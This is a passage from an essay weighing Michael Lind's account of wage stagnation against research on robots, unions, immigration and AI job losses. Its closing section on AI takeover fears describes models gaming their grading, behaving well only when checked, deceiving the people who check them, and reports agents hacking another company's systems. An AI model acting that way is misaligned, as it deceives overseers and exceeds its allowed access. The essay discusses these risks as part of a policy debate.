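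If Benanav is right, offshoring was less of a free choice than Lind believes. American firms that moved production in the 1960s and 1970s were responding to German and Japanese competitors, and those that stayed risked going out of business. His account also fits better than Lind's with the fact that factory work shrank nearly everywhere. Between 1970 and 2017, manufacturing's share of employment fell from 22 to 8 percent in the United States and from 29 to 17 percent in Germany, where unions kept much more of their power.

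Still, the German fall was smaller, even though German manufacturers use more robots. Benanav's explanation is that a country that automates well can take market share from one that doesn't. He also accepts that a slack labor market hurts workers most where they lack "powerful unions or labour laws", so Lind's argument could still explain a good deal. Slow growth may explain why workers everywhere lost bargaining power, but it doesn't explain why American workers had so little protection. The decision to build up Germany and Japan as exporters was also a policy, though managers did not adopt it to hold down wages.

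### Robots and other machines

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the commuting-zone method to industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint or assemble without an operator. They predicted each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and how quickly European firms in those industries had adopted robots. The study covered 1990 to 2007, when the United States added about one robot per thousand workers.

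Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent. The national effects are smaller because robots make goods cheaper for people elsewhere. The economists estimate them at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Sara Brown, writing for MIT's business school, puts the total at roughly 400,000 lost jobs. That is about a quarter of the 1.5 million that Autor and colleagues attributed to imports from China over the same years, although the comparison is loose because the larger number counts only factory jobs.

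The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* made a similar comparison using a 2017 draft of the robot study, and concluded that trade with China had eliminated four times as many jobs as robots had in the 2000s. The institute traced wage stagnation to "intentional policy decisions" on globalization, collective bargaining, labor standards and unemployment. This is very close to Lind's argument, except that the institute leaves out immigration and adds the government's failure to maintain full employment, to which Lind pays less attention.

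The institute's best argument is that automation has gone on for many decades, so its presence alone cannot explain why wages grew well in some periods and badly in others. By the institute's measures, which rely on productivity and investment in equipment and software, automation was rapid from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s and again in the late 1990s, when ordinary workers did well. It was slow from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when most of them did badly.

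Robots are only a small part of automation, however, and the effects of the rest are less clear. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that other information technology had no negative effect on jobs or wages. But Autor and colleagues found in 2013 that factory employment fell faster in places with more routine jobs, the kind that computers can most easily take over. This was true even after they accounted for Chinese imports.

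The strongest evidence against Lind is a later paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and estimated how much of each group's work machines and software had taken over. Wages fell behind for groups that had specialized in routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. These relative declines account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure between 1980 and 2016. The relationship held when the economists controlled for the decline of unions and the market power of large firms.

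The paper also undermines the argument from slow productivity growth, on which Lind, Cass and the Economic Policy Institute all rely. Suppose a machine costs $48,000 a year and replaces a worker who costs $50,000. The worker loses her job, but her employer saves only $2,000 a year. If she then takes a less productive job elsewhere, national productivity may hardly change. Millions of such replacements could greatly harm wages while barely affecting the productivity statistics that Lind's side cites.

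Lind has a partial answer, because the 50 to 70 percent refers to differences between groups, such as the gap between graduates and people who left school early. It does not explain why executives' pay pulled away from that of other graduates, or why pay as a whole lagged behind output. The measure is also open to some doubt, since the economists inferred automation partly from falls in labor's share of an industry's income, and breaking a union would also lower that share. Their controls reduce this doubt but do not remove it. Even so, the paper makes it very hard to maintain Lind's claim that companies did not cut labor costs by automating.

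### Unions

Income inequality in the United States was lower when unions were stronger. That correlation alone doesn't show that unions reduced inequality, since something else might have moved both. To investigate further, Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu recovered old opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, that asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. The polls used in their paper, *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), cover about 980,000 respondents and go back to 1936, decades before the government's own surveys covered union membership.

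Union households earned roughly 10 to 20 percent more than similar households throughout the period. At the mid-century peak, when members were less educated and less likely to be white than other Americans, the extra pay went to people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution. To test whether unions reduced inequality, the economists studied the legalization of unions in 1935 and the War Labor Board's orders during the Second World War, two federal interventions that raised membership much more in some states than in others. Inequality fell further in the states where they raised membership most.

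This is good support for Lind's story about the auto workers of 1925 and 1955, and it shows that law could change workers' bargaining power. It is less direct evidence about the period he cares most about. The two interventions explain part of the fall in inequality between the 1930s and the late 1940s. The decline of unions plausibly had the opposite effect, though not necessarily of the same size, and employers after 1980 had cheaper machines and cheaper foreign labor to turn to than employers in 1945.

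### Immigration

Immigration is the most contested of Lind's causes. The Cato Institute reviewer notes that *Hell to Pay* cites as evidence of harm a 1988 General Accounting Office report, which described several cases where American workers had lost their jobs to illegal immigrants. The reviewer counters with a National Academy of Sciences review of the research, in which a panel judged the overall effect on native-born workers' wages to be "very small". The panel thought that any harm falls mostly on earlier immigrants and on natives who did not finish high school.

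Economists have argued for decades over how the Mariel boatlift affected workers in Miami. In 1980 Fidel Castro allowed people to leave Cuba from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 came to the United States. Many settled in Miami and enlarged its labor force by around 7 percent within months. David Card compared Miami with similar cities in a 1990 paper and found almost no effect on the wages or employment of less-skilled workers. George Borjas reexamined the data in 2017, looking only at non-Hispanic men without a high school diploma, and found that their wages had dropped by 10 to 30 percent.

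Borjas had a good reason to narrow the group, since most of the Cubans had not finished high school and would have competed mainly with other workers who hadn't either. But narrowing it left him with very few men in each year's survey. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then showed that the survey had begun to include more low-earning Black men in Miami at about the same time, which could lower the average wage even if nobody's pay had changed. Borjas did not accept this, and the dispute continues.

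Even if Borjas is entirely right, his findings would support only part of Lind's argument, because they concern adults without a high school diploma. These adults are about a tenth of the population, while Lind's working class is well over half of it. Lind's better argument is that employers gain power when they can bring in a new workforce, because they have less to fear from a strike. Studies of average wages in a city are not designed to detect this effect. The cases in the 1988 report show that some employers have brought in new workforces, but not how often.

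## What Lind says about AI and what it implies for the debate

Lind accepts that automation can take jobs. He thinks machines did little to hurt factory workers after 1970, but he expects AI to destroy a great many professional jobs. In *The Lie of the White-Collar Job*, a February 2026 column that repeated his attack on the skills-gap explanation, he wrote that computers may soon cause "a mass extinction event for lawyers and doctors and professors".

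### Which jobs he expects AI to take

Lind begins by dividing the middle class in two. An upper-middle-class family has a well-paid job that requires a degree, an expensive house in a prestigious neighborhood, and paid help with children and aging parents. A lower-middle-class family has a decent job that usually requires only a high school diploma or some further training. Relatives provide most of the care for children and aging parents, and the house earns or saves money because someone runs a business from it, rents out a room or does the repairs. The lower middle class overlaps heavily with what Lind elsewhere calls the working class.

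Lind argues that the mass middle class America built after the Second World War was of the second kind, since only 7.7 percent of Americans had a degree in 1960. From the Reagan and Clinton years on, politicians, executives and universities encouraged everyone to aim for the first kind. Too many graduates competed for too few professional jobs, so the enlarged upper middle class was "unsustainable and bound to collapse", and AI may only speed up the collapse. Lind does not think technology drove the expansion, writing that the silicon chip "did not force Western democracies" to hand out so many diplomas.

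Lind expects software to replace middle managers, bankers who assess loans, and insurance staff who turn down claims. He thinks robots that can do the work of nurses, caregivers, police officers and mechanics will take longer. AI may also help some people in the lower middle class. A woman who sells cookies from her kitchen can use software to do her accounts and find customers, and remote monitoring may let a sick parent live at home. Lind thinks the main obstacles to this way of life are legal, so he wants to repeal zoning rules that ban home businesses, backyard apartments and lodgers.

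It is odd that Lind calls a loss of jobs inevitable, because when factories closed, he asked who had closed them. A bank that replaces its loan officers with software also makes a decision, and the loan officers could fairly object that "bound to collapse" makes it sound as if no one chose it. Lind could answer that software raises output per worker, while moving a factory to Mexico does not. But then the loan officers should have some say in how the bank divides the savings, as he would want for auto workers, and he doesn't propose that.

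His account of the professions is also hard to reconcile with his forecast. He writes that lawyers and doctors owe much of their income to professional associations that captured licensing and keep out cheaper competitors. If so, those associations will also have considerable influence over whether a machine may write a will or diagnose a patient. Middle managers have no such protection, so AI might destroy the jobs of the weaker half of the professional class and leave the professional cartels intact.

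A more serious problem is the effect on people who already do hands-on work. Some professionals who lose their jobs will train as nurses or mechanics. Lind believes employers gain power over workers when immigration brings in more people to compete for the same jobs. By the same reasoning, displaced professionals would weaken the working class's bargaining position, even if robots never became able to do hands-on work.

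Lind used to think less well of home businesses. In 2020 he told Sibarium that the ideal of the small producer was "a hundred years out of date", that almost all small businesses fail, and that a slight majority of Americans work for firms with at least 500 people. The two positions are compatible if the cookie business only supplements wages, which is how he usually describes it. But the household still depends on an employer, and zoning reform gives it no more power over that employer.

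### Basic income and household benefits

Many people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment want the government to send everyone a regular check. Elon Musk has gone further and called for a "universal high income", according to Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). The idea is that AI will make the economy much richer while leaving the average person without a job, so the government should share out some of the gains.

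In 2020, Lind gave Sibarium two objections to a universal basic income. His moral and political objection was that workers who can bargain collectively can make employers pay a living wage, so they don't need a stipend. He found it "profoundly humiliating" to tell people who work 40 hours a week that a few rich executives are the only productive members of society and will pay everyone else to keep quiet. His other objection was practical, since he did not believe that billionaires who hide their income in the Cayman Islands would consent to taxes to fund $12,000 a year for everyone, and he thought politicians would refuse to tax people who earn $100,000 or $200,000.

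The first objection holds only while employers need workers. If machines could do the work, a strike wouldn't threaten anyone. But Musk and others propose the checks for exactly that situation.

In his February 2026 column, Lind grants that advanced technology might conceivably cause widespread unemployment or lower most people's wages. In that case, he writes, the government could gradually increase the benefits that households already receive, such as Social Security, child allowances and food stamps. He thinks this would be easier than creating a universal stipend or giving everyone investments in stocks and bonds, like the "Trump Accounts" that he expects to fail. He says only professionals imagine that the choice is between a well-paid job and a dole. He has in mind a household of several generations that lives on the combined income from one person's job, another's side business and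 a grandparent's pension.

This is a sensible way to deal with moderate job losses, because the programs already exist and people defend them. If employment collapsed, however, both of his own objections would apply. The larger benefits would cost a great deal, and the same billionaires would have to pay for them. And if taking charity from an aristocracy is humiliating, food stamps seem worse than a check that goes to everyone, because people must prove that they are poor to get food stamps.

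### Data centers

In June 2026, *In Defense of Data Centers* (Lind, 2026) opposed two moratoriums on new data centers: a one-year moratorium that New York's legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed, and a national one introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Lind still supported some regulation. Data centers, which house AI systems, use enormous amounts of water and electricity, and he thought it "both reasonable and necessary" to stop them from draining local supplies or raising their neighbors' bills. He called the accelerationists, who reject all regulation of AI, "as misguided as the technophobes".

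Lind cites a Gallup survey from May to show what worries people. Among those who opposed data centers in their area, 50 percent mentioned effects on resources such as water and energy, 20 percent mentioned higher costs, and 16 percent mentioned pollution. Only 12 percent mentioned jobs, and 4 percent said they were scared of AI, distrusted it or thought it would take over.

These figures support his case for rules on water and power. They are poor evidence about how many people fear AI, because respondents were explaining why they opposed a data center. Someone who is very worried about superintelligence may still oppose a local data center because of her water bill.

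Lind then uses the same survey to argue nearly the opposite. In the survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans strongly oppose data centers, as do 55 percent of women and 43 percent of men. Since most data centers are built in Republican areas, he concludes that a Democratic woman in a big city "opposes data centers only because" her party does. But a few paragraphs earlier he wrote that most opponents had practical concerns rather than progressive ideology. We also can't tell from separate figures for party and sex where these women live or why they answered as they did.

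Lind's better argument against a moratorium is that every objection on Sanders's list, apart from the fear of runaway machines, would apply equally to a new factory, including one that a company was bringing back from China or Mexico. Lind wants those factories, so he does not want to give their opponents a precedent. He also points out that construction unions have often sided with developers against environmentalists.

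### Did AI cause the layoff?

Lind's argument implies a test for deciding whether AI caused a particular job loss, though he has not published one. When a company blames AI for a layoff, he would ask who made the decision, what else they could have done, whether the remaining workers now produce more, and whether cheaper workers, abroad or on visas, have taken over the work. The last two questions come from his distinction between automation and labor arbitrage.

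A dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia illustrates this. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the matter to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs, and let the workers stay. The union also accused the bank that year of cutting jobs in Australia while advertising similar ones in India.

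Managers chose the cuts and later reversed them, so they had an alternative. Output per worker had probably not risen enough to justify the layoff. Even the bank's own figure works out to 44 calls a week for each of the 45 workers, or about nine a day, which seems very few for a full-time job. It is less clear whether any of the work would have gone to India, because the bank's reversal did not settle that accusation.

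This case fits Lind's argument almost perfectly, because a union disproved a claim about technology and saved the jobs. But it involved only 45 people, and the failure of a voice bot in 2025 is weak evidence about the systems a bank can install at the end of 2026.

Other cases will be harder to classify. A company might give cheaper workers abroad an AI system that lets them do what only experienced staff at home could do before. Laying off the staff at home would then be both automation and arbitrage. Or a company might cut staff to pay for AI, in which case AI would have caused the job losses even though no machine was doing the work.

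Lind's critics might find the question about alternatives the most useful. Daron Acemoglu, whose research on automation is the strongest evidence against Lind's history, agrees with him that employers have a choice. Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that Acemoglu wants a "pro-worker" AI agenda, in which companies use the technology to complement people instead of replacing them. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that if AI had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, its destructive effects would very likely have been limited. This is much like Lind's view that the effect of technology on wages depends on bargaining power, though Krugman credits progressive taxes and strict regulation, including the antitrust policy that Lind considers a waste of time.

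Past automation may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues that AI could have a different effect from earlier machines because it automates cognitive tasks, has uses throughout the economy and can spread worldwide. Lind can fairly cite the survival of German unions after the arrival of industrial robots as evidence against technological determinism, but those robots did jobs such as welding car doors and left the unions with plenty of other members whom employers still needed.

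### What the job figures show so far

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the layoffs that American companies attribute to AI. The count is too high if some companies used AI as an excuse, as Lind would suspect, and too low if others replaced workers with AI without saying so. It also leaves out employers who simply stopped hiring.

AI may affect young workers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI.

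A general surplus of graduates should hurt young people even in jobs that AI cannot do. So if Lind replied that the market for graduates was going to shrink anyway, that would not easily explain why the exposed jobs fared worse. His questions about layoffs are less useful if employers are simply hiring fewer young people, since a company doesn't have to give a reason for not advertising a job, and there is no dismissed worker to bring a dispute.

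The journalist Brian Merchant thinks people are looking for the wrong kind of harm. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) writes that AI has so far mostly made workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. If he is right, talk of AI may be hiding harder work, as Resnikoff says talk of automation once did. But his account covers the effects of AI up to September 2026, and the systems are improving fast.

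### Fears that AI will escape human control

Lind offers very little argument against the fear of an AI takeover. In the data center column, he notes that Sanders put it last among his four reasons, and says that if a "Silicon God" really threatened to enslave or annihilate humanity, one would expect it to come first. This may be a fair criticism of Sanders's press release, but a politician might also put the water bill first because voters care about it more. Either way, the order of the list has no bearing on what AI systems will do.

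Lind explains why in the same column, in a passage about the Keystone oil pipeline. In 2011 two Democratic congressmen demanded an investigation into whether the Koch brothers, major Republican donors, would profit from the pipeline. Lind calls this demagogy. If the pipeline was bad, he writes, "it was bad no matter who profited from it", and if it served the public, its investors were irrelevant.

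Lind is right, and the principle also limits his own method. An employer may profit from saying that AI made a layoff necessary, and the claim may still be true. The employer's motive is a reason to check the claim by examining the output and finding out where the work went.

The same applies to the heads of AI companies who warn that their products could be catastrophic. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) treats these warnings as misdirection. He complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talk about the danger as though they were "passive witnesses" to something inevitable that others ought to prevent. This is almost exactly Lind's fifth premise, and it is a good point about responsibility, since these men run the companies building the systems. But an executive who wants to avoid blame for a danger may still be describing it accurately.

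The technical case rests on how companies train AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. Training rewards a model for high scores, so the model may learn to game the grading instead of helping people. A capable enough model that learned this could behave well when people can check its work and pursue something else when they cannot.

This argument does not depend on who belongs to the managerial overclass. Lind's class theory might explain why executives keep building such models, or why they want to write the rules themselves, but a model that games its grading would do so whether oligarchs or a trade union owned it. Barrett mentions that in July 2026 autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Judging how worrying that is requires knowing what the agents were trained to do and why nobody stopped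 them.

One can also accept the danger without ignoring class. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely considers the risks existential and argues that managing them will mean confronting the AI industry's concentrated power. Lind could take the same position without giving up any of his five premises.

Lind (2026) argues in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to regulate AI. He cites both Donald Trump and Lina Khan, the former antitrust regulator, in support. Khan's post supports this view only in part, since she also wrote that the government "can and must pursue any new efforts" while it enforces the laws it has. Lind rejects self-regulation by the industry, partly because most of the successful examples come from businesses that can do the public little harm, such as video games. He is also skeptical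 of a comprehensive new law because "there is no 'one' AI"; he sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defense and other fields.

This is sound for many purposes. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic program better than a general AI office could. But a hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same model, and if it has learned in training to deceive the people who check it, all three have the problem at once. The hospital's regulator would see only the hospital's part of it. Khan points out that prosecutors can already charge companies for dangerous products, but prosecution usually comes after the harm, and people who fear a loss of control doubt that anyone could still prosecute by then.
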